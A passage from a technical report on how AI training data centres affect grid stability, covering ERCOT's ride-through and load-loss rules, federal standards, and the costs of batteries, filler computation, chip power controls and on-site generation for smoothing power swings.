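ERCOT therefore searched its operating history for the moment when the grid had the least room to reduce generation. It chose a snapshot from 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024, when inertia was moderate and downward reserve was smallest. Batteries supplied 582 MW of that reserve. The lowest-inertia hours were less severe because they usually come with plenty of wind and solar power that can be turned down. The engineers then removed load from the model and assumed it did not come back.

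The sudden loss of load that the ERCOT grid can tolerate depends on the grid's inertia and the need to keep frequency below 60.4 Hz, according to GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025), a third-party account of an ERCOT working group. ERCOT's *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (2025) used a threshold of 2,600 MW. By April 2026, ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) gave 3,200 MW and cited a December 2025 analysis.

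The increase probably reflects newer grid conditions. The first study left out all generation, load and transmission lines added after March 2024. In July 2025, ERCOT said it was extending the study to recent cases with the resources then available, and to other combinations of inertia and downward reserve. Texas has added many batteries since the first study's cutoff, and batteries can absorb surplus power almost immediately. A change in the frequency criterion could also have contributed.

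The formula for the initial rate of frequency change gives the rough scale. *Status Update* (Kang, 2025), an ERCOT presentation, uses about 174 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy as a low-inertia case. The last column below assumes that frequency starts at 60 Hz and no generator or battery responds.

| Load lost | Initial rise in frequency | Time to reach 60.4 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 0.17 Hz/s | 2.3 s |
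| 2,600 MW | 0.45 Hz/s | 0.9 s |
| 3,200 MW | 0.55 Hz/s | 0.7 s |
| 5,000 MW | 0.86 Hz/s | 0.5 s |

ERCOT also looked for ways to protect the grid without changing the data centres. Its *PGRR Comments* (June 2026) reported that transmission equipment such as synchronous condensers, spinning machines that support voltage, reduced the loss in some simulated faults but made a negligible difference in others, "even with absurd amounts of added devices". A new reserve service that would cut generation quickly raised the tolerable loss only marginally. Most of the remedy therefore has to come from the data centres themselves.

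### The Texas ride-through rule

The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved ERCOT's ride-through rule, NOGRR282, on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. The rule covers large computational loads, which include AI sites and crypto mines. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the final text. The rule mainly requires a site to stay connected for a minimum time at each voltage level, with the voltage measured where the site takes power from the grid.

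| Voltage, as a share of nominal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | Continuous |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

The shortest time on the curve, 0.15 seconds, is nine cycles, so the curve covers faults that clear in the normal four to seven cycles. It gives less protection when a breaker fails. In December 2022, a fault in West Texas lasted 20 cycles, or a third of a second, and about 180 loads of all kinds each reduced their draw by more than 2 MW. Under the new rule, a site could still disconnect during such a fault if its voltage fell below half the normal level.

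The rule also limits how far a site may reduce its draw while it stays connected. Between 80% and 90% of nominal voltage, the site may reduce its draw only in proportion to the sag. The same limit applies between 50% and 80%, but until 2028 only to equipment capable of meeting it. Below 50%, the site may cut its draw as far as it needs to. In all three cases, it must return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of voltage recovering above 90%.

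For voltage sags below 80%, a site may instead switch briefly to its own supply. It must then begin to return to the grid within a quarter of a second of the voltage recovering and reach 90% within half a second.

Kang's simulations explain the 50% threshold. They covered more than 30 critical faults, and every load with capabilities like those in the rule stayed connected. Kang then varied the voltage at which loads stopped drawing power altogether. With a threshold of 80%, one critical fault temporarily removed 7,251 MW, and the frequency response was worse than in the other cases. The loss was 3,100 MW at 50% and 1,750 MW at 20%, and the frequency response was good in both cases. ERCOT's *Status Update Evaluation of Voltage Ride Through Requirement* (2026) later tested reconnection times of one and two seconds at two levels of inertia.

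The rule also covers the kind of counter that disconnected the Virginia sites. A site may not disconnect merely because it has counted a certain number of sags, if it could ride through each one individually. If its equipment needs a counter, the site must withstand at least six sags or swells in 90 seconds. As an exception, cooling equipment may shut down when voltage falls below 35%.

Sites must stay connected indefinitely while the grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds if it leaves that range but stays between 57.5 and 63 Hz. They should also keep their power draw within 10% of its earlier level. A training cluster with a 40% power swing could not do this even if its protection worked perfectly, so smoothing the swing would make this limit easier to meet as well.

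### Whether the limit caps the size of a site

ERCOT wants to make the 3,200 MW figure a planning criterion through a separate proposal, PGRR122. The first version, in November 2024, would have limited the loss from any single contingency (the failure of a line, transformer or other element) to 1,000 MW. ERCOT raised the limit in June 2026, after it completed its studies and its board endorsed the ride-through rule. In August, ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026) specified that the total counts only load that stays off after the event, not momentary reductions.

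If the whole 1 GW cluster disconnected, it would use up 31% of the limit. Losing its 5 GW successor would exceed the limit by 1,800 MW, so that site could connect without full ride-through only if more than 36% of its load stayed on the grid and no other vulnerable load was close enough to drop out in the same fault. If the fault occurred during a synchronization pause, the grid would lose 3,000 MW, just within the limit, but ERCOT's assessments assume that each site draws its full approved capacity.

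A site that rides through low voltage adds almost nothing to the total loss, whatever its size. ERCOT's April comments apply the 3,200 MW limit to computational load in a given area that is susceptible to tripping at low voltage. Under the August text, if no transmission upgrade costing less than $200 million solves the problem, ERCOT may limit the load it allocates to the sites that contribute to the loss. The criterion therefore doesn't limit the size of a site that can ride through.

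Ride-through does not help when a fault on the site's own connection makes the breakers cut the site off. ERCOT approved a rule for this case in May 2025. *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) explains that no single contingency, including the loss of two circuits on a shared tower, may cut off more than 1,000 MW in this way. The 1 GW cluster just fits behind one connection. The 5 GW successor would need either enough spare lines that losing one cuts off nothing, or at least five blocks with separate connections. The rule restricts how a campus is wired and adds to its cost, but five blocks can still stand side by side.

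Momentary reductions are a more serious complication at 5 GW. A fault near the campus could push the voltage at every building below half its normal level at once. The rule would then allow the campus to drop its full 5,000 MW load during the fault and for up to two seconds afterwards, but by the table above, frequency would reach 60.4 Hz in only half a second. That estimate is pessimistic, because batteries and generators would respond within that time and the load could return gradually. But 5,000 MW lies between the 3,100 MW that gave a good frequency response in Kang's simulations and the 7,251 MW that gave a worse one.

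A 5 GW site might therefore comply with NOGRR282 and still need its own study. It would be sensible for the developer to aim to return its load to the grid within half a second, as the rule already requires of sites that switch briefly to their own supply. Even then, the 10% shortfall that the rule permits after recovery would be 500 MW for a site this size.

A smaller site can run into the limit if it can't ride through a voltage disturbance and is near other large loads that could disconnect at the same time. In *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, Cheng (2026) found two groups of large loads in West Texas that could lose 5,438 and 5,914 MW at full approved capacity. Neither group would have room for a 1 GW site without ride-through. ERCOT staff told a committee in December 2025 that the operating limit would be specific to each region, according to ERCOT's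 *APPROVED Minutes ROS 20251204* (2026).

The 3,200 MW figure may also change. In its *PGRR Comments* (2026), the utility Oncor objected to fixing it in the planning guide, because the danger from a given loss depends on inertia, total demand and the mix of power stations. ERCOT agreed to a review of the figure at least every two years. Oncor also objected to the cost cap on transmission upgrades, but ERCOT kept it because planners might otherwise spend their time on expensive projects with marginal benefits.

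### The industry's objections

Opponents of NOGRR282 doubted that sites could meet the requirements, that suitable equipment was available and that ERCOT had the authority to impose them. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, proposed different voltage and frequency thresholds and a later cut-off date for exemptions, and Google supported the coalition's version. The developer SB Energy asked for another year to comply.

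The technical objection had some effect. ERCOT revised its draft several times after talks with developers and equipment makers. Until 2028, the final text requires the proportional response between 50% and 80% of nominal voltage only from sites capable of it, and lets a site disconnect if voltage stays above 108% for five seconds and threatens sensitive equipment. These concessions suggest that some current equipment could not meet the full standard, which supports the industry's complaint about the timing more than the one about the aim.

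Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large power users, argued that state law gives ERCOT no authority over retail customers. It wanted ERCOT to issue guidance and leave binding requirements to the local utilities. ERCOT replied that the law makes it responsible for the reliability of the whole network and doesn't limit that responsibility to certain kinds of company. It also said that frequency is the same across the system, so a patchwork of local rules would leave the risk in place. This engineering argument is persuasive, however a court might rule on the legal one.

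The Texas Blockchain Council, a crypto-industry group, said that owners would have to redesign or replace existing infrastructure to comply. The council and the power companies Vistra and Intersect also objected that the rule was retroactive. ERCOT answered that the rule applies only to future conduct and exempts sites that were operating or far advanced by 14 November 2025, the day it proposed the rule. Moving that date to mid-April 2026 would have exempted at least another 10,000 MW, more than three times the load that ERCOT considers safe to lose at once.

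Google had raised a different objection to the proposed cap on load loss in February 2025, when the figure was still 1,000 MW. Its *PGRR Comments* (2025) called the cap unnecessary because ERCOT could already limit the load at any one connection point. The events in Virginia weaken that argument because about 60 load points dropped out together in 2024, none of which lost more than 85 MW.

### Federal rules

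Outside Texas, the rules on ride-through are less specific. NERC issued an alert on large loads in September 2025 and raised it to Level 3, the highest level, in May 2026. The Level 3 alert lists essential actions for the companies that run the grid. They must report their response, but an alert does not carry the penalties of a mandatory standard. ESIG's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), a set of workshop slides on NERC's programme, describes the alerts as a way to fill a gap in knowledge while NERC develops standards. According to the slides, sites should coordinate their protection with that of the local grid and should not reduce demand during faults that clear normally.

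On 16 July 2026, six days before the second Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made NERC's timetable binding. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) requires NERC to submit a first set of standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026. FERC expects NERC to submit rules for registering the companies responsible for these loads by the same date. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

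The order sets neither a ride-through curve nor a maximum size. A standard that NERC files becomes enforceable only after FERC approves it, so a developer outside Texas still depends mainly on what the local utility writes into the connection agreement.

### Existing sites and construction schedules

The three Texas measures treat existing sites differently.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Existing sites |
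|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW per contingency | Approved May 2025 | Load that one failure on the network can cut off | Exempt if the connection study came before 1 June 2025 |
| NOGRR282 | In effect since 1 August 2026 | Behaviour during voltage and frequency disturbances | Exempt if operating or far advanced by 14 November 2025 |
| 3,200 MW criterion (PGRR122) | Before ERCOT's board in late November 2026 | Load that stays off after a fault | ERCOT may curtail them |

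ERCOT's *PGRR122* (2024), its tracking page for the proposal, shows that the technical advisory committee recommended approval on 18 November 2026.

An existing site that is exempt from the ride-through rule is still not guaranteed its full power. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identified four groups of loads that could each lose more than 3,200 MW if all their members drew their approved maximum. None drew that much in June 2026. If a group comes close, ERCOT may impose operating limits on it. An exempt site could then lose computing time because its neighbours grew, and better ride-through equipment would be one way to avoid this.

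A site subject to NOGRR282 that fails to ride through a grid disturbance has 90 days from ERCOT's request to report the cause. It then has another 90 days to submit a plan and normally 180 more to carry it out. If the site poses an imminent risk, ERCOT can order it off the grid immediately, which would disrupt a months-long training run far more than the original disturbance.

Since February 2026, every planned large load has had to pass a quarterly stability study before it first draws power. In Cheng's timetable, the required documents for a site starting between October and December are due by 1 May, at least five months ahead, and ERCOT completes the study by the end of July. If the study finds that a fault could remove more than 3,200 MW, ERCOT will connect the site only with an operating limit.

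The ride-through rule does not seem to have stopped construction. Cooper (2026) writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first facilities built to the Texas standard are about to come online. He heads ON.energy, a supplier with an interest in such rules, but that claim will be easy to check. A separate political measure has affected schedules more directly. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that Texas paused new data-centre connections during an audit requested by the governor, which ERCOT aimed to finish by December.

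An existing site loses its exemption from NOGRR282 if it makes a change large enough to require a new connection study. A developer who expanded an exempt 1 GW campus into the 5 GW successor would therefore have to bring the original buildings up to the standard along with the new ones. In August 2026 ERCOT's technical advisory committee also recommended a review of smaller changes that might affect ride-through, according to ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026).

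## Pricing the means of keeping the run at one site

A developer who keeps the run at one site can make the chips draw power while they wait, put storage between the chips and the grid, or build a private power plant. The first option wastes energy throughout the run, whereas most of the cost of storage or a power plant comes up front. The calculations below assume an electricity price of $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and energy costs are proportional to that price.

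### Filling the pauses with extra computation

The cheapest method to install is software that gives idle GPUs pointless work. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, engineers wrote a command for this called pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup, named after PyTorch, a software library for training models.

Choukse and colleagues built a more refined version, Firefly, which runs as a second program on each GPU alongside the training job. Firefly checks the GPU's activity every millisecond and runs matrix multiplications when activity falls below a preset level. The GPU's counters don't show which program is active, so Firefly has to pause its multiplications periodically to check whether training has resumed. Firefly could hold a GPU at up to 100% of its thermal design power and slowed the training job by less than 5%.

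Even a slowdown of a few per cent is expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A 5% slowdown would therefore waste capacity worth $2.2 billion per gigawatt.

The electricity costs much less. If the pause fills half of each cycle, holding the 1 GW cluster at a steady 1,000 MW adds 200 MW to its average draw, or 1.75 million MWh a year, which costs about $88 million. If the pause fills a tenth of the cycle, the cost falls to $18 million. Both figures are within Ontiveros and colleagues' estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year for a gigawatt site.

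Firefly also has weaknesses that matter more at scale. The filler and the training job share one software context on the GPU, so a crash in one can bring down the other. Firefly's frequent counter reads use processor cores and data bandwidth that the training job may need. In a rented cluster, the customer controls the GPUs directly, so the cloud provider can't install Firefly without the customer's cooperation, and the two may have to retune it whenever the training job changes.

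Google has built smoothing into the compiler for its own AI chips. Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, report that this can reduce power fluctuations by 47%. The same reduction would leave the 1 GW cluster with a swing of 212 MW.

### Power floors and ramp limits in the chip

With the GB200, NVIDIA moved this function into the chip. The operator sets how fast each GPU may raise or lower its power draw, the minimum power it draws during pauses, and how long it stays at that minimum after work stops. The GPU's power controller enforces these settings, so no second program competes with the training job.

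Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on GB200s with the floor at 65% of thermal design power, using a program that switched between high and low load. When they simulated a 90% floor on the waveform from their H100 training job, energy use rose by 10.5%. The same increase would add 84 MW to the 1 GW cluster's average draw of 800 MW and cost $37 million a year.

A 90% floor alone cannot keep a cluster's power draw within a strict utility's limit on variation, such as the 10% in Choukse and colleagues' example. A GPU may exceed its rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time, and the GB200's cap on these peaks cannot be set below 110%. The draw can therefore vary by at least 20% of the rated power.

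In the reference case, if the GPUs account for 600 MW of the site's demand, the remaining range is 120 MW at 1 GW and 600 MW at 5 GW. The racks' power supplies normally absorb the brief peaks, which would halve the range to 60 MW and 300 MW, but ATC allows only 25 MW. Choukse and colleagues suggest adding Firefly-like software where the floor is not enough, but this would again have the software's drawbacks.

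The feature also wears out, at a rate that depends on how often the operator uses it and how much extra energy it burns. The GB200 has a lifetime counter for it. Choukse and colleagues expect the feature to last reasonably well compared with a GPU's typical five years, but say that only real training jobs will show whether it does.

Chip controls are better suited to starts and stops. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes the newer GB300 system, which raises the GPUs' power cap gradually at the start of a job. If the job ends abruptly, the GPUs switch to a mode that burns power to hold their draw for a while in case training resumes, then reduce it at a rate the grid can follow.

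Burning power through a stop is cheap at 1 GW. A straight ramp from power P to zero at rate R uses

E = P² / (2R).

A ten-minute ramp from 1,000 MW uses 83 MWh, which costs about $4,200. At Southern Company's limit of 20 MW per minute, a ramp uses 417 MWh, or $21,000. The 5 GW successor would need 10,400 MWh, or $520,000, because it starts from five times the power and takes five times as long. One complete stop a day would cost $190 million a year for the successor, compared with $8 million for the smaller cluster. Most interruptions would cost less because the job restarts before the ramp is complete.

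However, power burning requires working chips and cooling. If a fault cuts power to the racks or stops the pumps, demand falls at once unless other equipment on the site can take up the load.

### How much storage the swing needs

Storage avoids most of this waste. It charges while the chips pause and discharges while they compute, so the grid supplies a steady average. Let S be the swing, T the length of the cycle and q the share of the cycle that the pause fills. During the pause, demand is S(1 − q) below its average for a time qT, so the energy that the storage must absorb is

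E = S × T × q × (1 − q).

For the 1 GW cluster with equal phases, this is 200 megajoules (MJ), or about 0.06 MWh. With a pause that fills a tenth of the cycle, it is 72 MJ. But the storage has to handle high power. With equal phases, it charges and discharges at 200 MW. With the short pause, it charges at 360 MW and discharges at 40 MW.

The power rating therefore determines the cost. A common grid battery can run for two hours at full power, thousands of times longer than a training cycle requires. A ten-minute ramp to zero takes about 1,500 times as much energy as one cycle, and the storage must absorb the full 1,000 MW at the start.

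Constant cycling also wears batteries out. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that supercapacitors tolerate extremely frequent charging and discharging with little degradation. They hold little energy, so they are better suited to handling the power swings of the training cycle than to handling a stop in training.

### Storage in the rack

Choukse and colleagues favour putting energy storage in each rack. Pooling storage for a whole building would save no capacity, because the servers in a synchronous job all pause together. Rack storage also shields the building's power equipment from power swings, and a failed unit affects only one rack.

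The power supplies in NVIDIA's GB300 contain capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU and take up about half of the supply's volume. In NVIDIA's test on a power shelf in a GB200 rack, the capacitors reduced peak grid draw by 30% while the rack trained a language model. But 65 joules would offset a 560-watt drop in power, like that of an H100, for only about a tenth of a second, so the capacitors can smooth rapid fluctuations much better than a two-second cycle.

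The Vera Rubin system, which NVIDIA planned to ship in the second half of 2026, stores 400 joules per GPU in capacitors. Its GPUs monitor the capacitors' charge and adjust their power accordingly. NVIDIA says this makes "massive battery packs" unnecessary as protection against large power swings.

A rack of 72 GPUs stores 28.8 kJ in its capacitors and, according to Mughees and colleagues, draws 190 to 230 kW. Epoch AI finds that a site typically draws about 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment. The capacitors at the reference case's 1,000 MW site could therefore supply 96 to 117 MJ, and only if they could discharge completely.

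The capacitors would store about half of the 200 MJ that the cluster needs with equal phases, so a swing of roughly 170 to 210 MW would remain. They would store enough for the short pause, which needs 72 MJ. NVIDIA's claim is therefore plausible for jobs with short cycles or well-overlapped communication. For a ten-minute ramp, the capacitors would hold about one three-thousandth of the necessary energy, so the system also needs its power-burning mode.

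In *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) at Stanford describe a rack power supply they built with much more storage. It combines a battery with an electronic converter that opposes any rapid change in the rack's demand, and it requires no changes to the training software. The prototype handles 10 kilowatts, and in the laboratory its grid-side draw never changed by more than 10% of rated power per second, as designed.

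In their equations, a single setting ω, measured per second, controls how slowly the filter lets the grid-side draw follow the rack. If demand drops by D, the steepest ramp is ωD and the battery must absorb D/ω. In the reference case, at the prototype's setting of 0.1 per second, a 400 MW square-wave swing would shrink to about 20 MW, and its 0.5 Hz component to about 8 MW. The 1 GW cluster would then meet both ATC's 25 MW limit and Southern Company's 10 MW cap in normal training.

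The 5 GW successor would still swing by 100 MW at that setting. To meet the same limits, it would need about a quarter of the prototype's ω. A complete stop would then require about 56 MWh of storage, 20 times the 2.8 MWh required for the 1 GW cluster, although the site is five times as large.

Meeting a ramp limit takes far more storage. At the prototype's setting, a complete stop of the 1 GW cluster would still reduce its draw by 100 MW in the first second, while ATC allows 0.5 MW per second. Slowing the filter to ATC's rate would require 556 MWh of storage. The prototype's battery is so oversized that 1 GW of such racks would hold about 740 MWh, which would be enough if the batteries were nearly empty when the cluster stopped. A 5 GW cluster would need 13,900 MWh, almost four times what its racks would hold.

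The prototype's parts cost about $3,500, or $350 million per gigawatt of rack power. Volume production could lower that, but the figure excludes assembly, installation and profit. In a separate demonstration on a small server, a software filler used 19% more energy than the filter did. An oversized battery probably lasts much longer under constant shallow cycling, but the group calls for more experiments on battery life.

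### Batteries for the whole site

A developer can instead put large batteries at the site's grid connection. In *Wärtsilä on why AI data centres need BESS to smooth demand* (Bonner, 2026), Scott Blalock of Wärtsilä, a battery supplier, gives a rule of thumb that the battery's power should match the full change in load, with a two-hour duration as a starting point. For the reference case, that means 400 MW and 800 MWh at 1 GW, and 2,000 MW and 4,000 MWh at 5 GW. The rule comes from a vendor, but the short-pause case, which needs 360 MW of charging power, supports it.

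A battery like this at the 1 GW site would discharge 2,400 MWh a day, in many small discharges that add up to three full ones. If a tenth of that energy is lost as heat, the loss averages about 10 MW and would cost $4 million a year, far less than filler computation.

How well such a battery works depends on how quickly it learns what the load is doing. Suppose it copies the swing exactly but acts late by a time τ. At frequency f, the fraction of the swing that remains is

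2 × |sin(πfτ)|.

When the load fluctuates at 0.5 Hz, a battery that responds 10 milliseconds late leaves 3% of the fluctuation, and one that responds 100 milliseconds late leaves 31%. At high frequencies the battery makes the fluctuation larger, because its correction arrives when the load has already reversed. With a 10-millisecond delay, this begins at about 17 Hz, which is in the range where fluctuations can twist generator shafts.

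Lyu and colleagues, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, simulated a 300 MW battery that receives measurements of the data centre's current. The battery removed the fluctuations completely when there was no delay, but failed with a delay of about 10 milliseconds, the limit a battery manufacturer had told them it could meet. The signal was the alternating current itself, and 10 milliseconds is more than half of a 60 Hz cycle, so the battery's current was badly out of phase with the load's.

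They solved this by predicting the current from its recent values. The swing then fell from 375 to 47 MW and the fastest ramp from 372 to 21 MW per second. These figures are averages over one-second windows, so shorter spikes could be larger. Fluctuations between 10 and 30 Hz grew by 24%, as expected from the formula, and those between 30 and 60 Hz grew almost tenfold from a very low level. With a delay of about 20 milliseconds, the battery removed 80% of the swing, and fluctuations between 10 and 30 Hz doubled.

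Grid-forming batteries tolerate longer delays because they set their own voltage waveform instead of following the grid's, so part of their response is immediate and needs no message. In *Mitigating Rapid AI Data Center Power Fluctuations with Grid-Forming Battery Storage*, Lyu, Du and colleagues simulated 300 MW of these batteries beside 400 MW of computing load. The better of their two control schemes was almost unaffected by delays of up to 100 milliseconds but began to oscillate at 200. The other stayed stable but settled more slowly. Typical delays were about 200 milliseconds in battery plants built around 2020 and are about 100 in recent ones, so a developer can't assume that an older design will work.

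The better scheme reduced the swing by 77% on a fairly weak grid but by only 54% on a strong one. The load disturbs voltage and frequency less on a strong grid, so the battery reacts less. A developer who chooses a strong connection to protect the grid therefore gets less smoothing from this kind of battery.

Neither result would satisfy ATC. The prediction method would leave a swing of about 50 MW at the 1 GW cluster and 250 MW at 5 GW. The grid-forming scheme on a strong grid would leave 184 MW and 920 MW. A site battery would therefore have to be combined with rack storage or a power floor, and Choukse and colleagues recommend such a combination for the largest sites.

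Ontiveros and colleagues describe a proposal by Tesla, which sells site batteries, to use them during brief voltage sags as well. When the data centre's uninterruptible power supplies switch to their own batteries, the site battery charges from the grid at the same rate, so the load on the grid doesn't drop. This could help a site meet ride-through rules. The site battery must be able to draw as much power as the whole site and have room to charge, whereas a battery that covers the site during a power shortage has to start full. One battery can do both jobs only if the operator reserves part of its capacity for each.

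### Synchronous condensers

Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that synchronous condensers for a 1 GW data centre would cost $10 million to $20 million, far less than any battery. But Mughees and colleagues point out that a condenser strengthens the grid without changing the data centre's load profile.

That means condensers can't help a site meet limits set in megawatts, like those of ATC and Southern Company. They could help it meet Dominion Energy's limit on voltage fluctuation, which is easier to meet on a strong network. They may also make the site's own electronics more stable. Mughees and colleagues simulated a 1 GW data centre with a central uninterruptible power supply and found that the damping ratio of one voltage oscillation fell from 23% to 15% as the grid became weaker. The system stayed stable throughout, so the result supports adding some strength at a weak connection but doesn't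 prove that a gigawatt site needs it.

### Generating power on site

A developer can also leave the grid and build its own plant. The site then avoids the grid's limits on ramps, swings and load loss, as well as the wait for new transmission lines. But a private plant spreads the swing over only a few generators instead of the hundreds on a large grid, so the reference cluster would move the frequency of an isolated 1.5 GW plant by about 1 Hz in each cycle.

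No turbine can change its output fast enough to follow such a load. Mughees and colleagues give ramp rates of 20 to 60 MW per minute for simple-cycle gas turbines and piston engines, and 8 to 20 MW per minute for combined-cycle plants. Small nuclear reactors, which they expect between 2028 and 2032, are even slower.

However, the load still acts on the turbines' shafts. In *The Power Problem Behind AI*, Benson and Surbella write that swings in training load frequently cause metal fatigue in the turbines of off-grid data centres, leading to expensive repairs and outages. They also call off-grid power a stopgap because of its cost. They work for Emerson, which sells control systems for such plants. Blalock told Bonner that an off-grid AI site is "basically impossible" without batteries. Both sources have something to sell, but the frequency calculation supports them.

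The most visible example is xAI (now SpaceXAI), the company behind the Grok models. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, counts 12 gas turbines with about 198 MW, 300 MW of grid power and 119 Tesla Megapack batteries with about 120 MW at Colossus 1, xAI's first large site in Memphis. *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026) reports that xAI first planned to run the site off-grid but returned to the grid because the load was damaging the turbines. This evidence is second-hand, since Owen is summarizing a CNBC film, but it fits the mechanism.

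The newer Colossus 2 site draws on a former Duke Energy power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SemiAnalysis, which published Ontiveros and colleagues' study, describes the plant and the power lines that connect it to the data centre. In July 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines at Southaven by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).

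Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Megapack batteries at Colossus 2 in a July 2026 satellite image. If they are the same type as those at Colossus 1, they can deliver about 725 MW, more than the reference cluster's 400 MW swing. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) notes that neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI has confirmed the number. It adds that the batteries could let the campus disconnect for four hours when the local utility is short of power, so their total capacity doesn't show how much is for smoothing.

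An off-grid developer saves time but still has to pay for smoothing, because the turbines need at least as much protection as the grid would.

### The cost at 1 GW and 5 GW

The battery prices in the table come from Lazard's June 2024 estimate, cited by Ontiveros and colleagues, of $38 million to $80 million for 100 MW with a two-hour duration. Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) allows a rough check. If $375 million bought all 720 Megapacks, each megawatt cost about $520,000, which is within Lazard's range. But the article gives the figure as "more than" $375 million and appeared eight months before the satellite image, so the true price may be higher.

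| | 1 GW cluster | 5 GW successor |
|---|---|---|
| Filler energy, pause fills half the cycle | $88 million a year | $438 million a year |
| Filler energy, pause fills a tenth of the cycle | $18 million a year | $88 million a year |
| Battery that matches the swing | $152–320 million | $760 million–1.6 billion |
| Battery that matches the full load | $380–800 million | $1.9–4.0 billion |
| Active filters, prototype parts only | $350 million | $1.75 billion |
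| Synchronous condensers | $10–20 million | $50–100 million |
| Data centre, at $44 billion per gigawatt | $44 billion | $220 billion |

A battery that matches the swing costs 0.3–0.7% as much as the data centre, and one that matches the full load costs 0.9–1.8%. These shares use Epoch AI's cost figure, which is for a gigawatt of server power. A site that draws 1 GW in total costs closer to $30 billion, which raises both shares by about half. Over five years, filler energy would cost up to $438 million at 1 GW, more than the battery that could replace it. Using power from a small reactor, at the $90 to $170 per MWh that Mughees and colleagues give, would double or triple the filler energy cost.

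Storage also brings a saving that isn't in the table. Once storage removes the swing, the 1 GW cluster draws a steady 800 MW, so the developer could ask for a smaller grid connection or run a quarter more chips on the same one. Where power is scarce, this may be worth more than the battery costs.

The shares of the data centre's cost stay the same at 5 GW if the cost is proportional to the power swing. They rise where the utility sets a fixed ramp limit, because the energy in a ramp then grows with the square of the site's size. A two-hour battery that matches the full 5 GW load holds 10,000 MWh, which is slightly too little to ramp the site down at 20 MW per minute, even if the battery starts empty. A four-hour battery would be enough. It would cost $3.8 billion to $7.9 billion at Lazard's prices, or 1.7–3.6% of the data centre's cost, which is still too small a share to rule out a 5 GW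 site.

### Delivery time

Software fillers and chip controls add almost no delay, because they run on hardware the developer is buying anyway. NVIDIA's rack storage arrives with the racks, and the company says the GB300's power supplies will also be available for GB200 systems. The Stanford filter is still a prototype, and a developer who needs thousands of units would first have to find a manufacturer.

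Site batteries have so far kept pace with construction. Epoch AI (2026) judged from satellite images that the first battery installation at Colossus 2 was complete on 19 October 2025, about when the site's first 110,000 GB200 processors started operating. xAI was still receiving Tesla's Megapack batteries a month later. Elon Musk runs both companies, so other customers may wait longer.

According to Mughees and colleagues, gas turbines take one to two years to build, compared with seven to ten for new transmission. Epoch AI found that large sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. On-site gas generation can therefore be ready in time for all but the fastest projects, and smoothing equipment is unlikely to be the slowest part of a project that waits for a new transmission line.

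### Performance at full scale

Nobody has published a grid-side measurement of a gigawatt training site with its smoothing equipment in operation. The best physical tests are much smaller. NVIDIA instrumented a single power shelf, and the Stanford prototype handles 10 kW. The results for the 90% power floor and the 300 MW batteries come from simulations. Colossus 2 shows that a developer can install hundreds of megawatts of batteries, but its operator has not published how steady the site's draw is.

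Rack-level results are likely to carry over better than those for site batteries. If every rack keeps its ramp within a fixed share of its power, the whole site does too. A site battery must coordinate many inverters through a communication network, and its performance varies with the strength of the grid. Its inverters could also interact with a weak grid, as the power supplies did in the 14.7 Hz oscillation in Dominion's territory.

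The load may change after the developer has bought the equipment. Blalock says that chip makers closely guard their load profiles, that each new generation can behave differently, and that a change in training methods could push a battery beyond what it was built for. Lengthening the cycle from two seconds to ten would raise the 1 GW cluster's storage requirement to 1,000 MJ per cycle, and Vera Rubin's capacitors would cover only about a tenth of that.

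Choukse and colleagues want a backstop that monitors the site's power for oscillations at dangerous frequencies and slows the job when they appear. If slowing the job fails, the backstop would disconnect circuits. At 5 GW, it would have to do this gradually to avoid a sudden loss of load. The developer can reduce the risk by building the campus in blocks and measuring each block's draw at the grid connection before adding the next. If power swings are limited to 25 MW for the whole campus, five blocks that swing together could vary by only 5 MW each.

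## Splitting a synchronous run over dedicated fibre

The five blocks of the 5 GW successor could be built in five regions instead of on one campus and still train one model, but they would have to exchange results over long-distance fibre at every step. The slowdown depends mainly on how the developer divides the work and how much data each step covers.

### What has to travel between sites

With data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch and exchanges gradients with the other sites once per step. With pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next site. With tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication and must combine their partial results before starting the next one.

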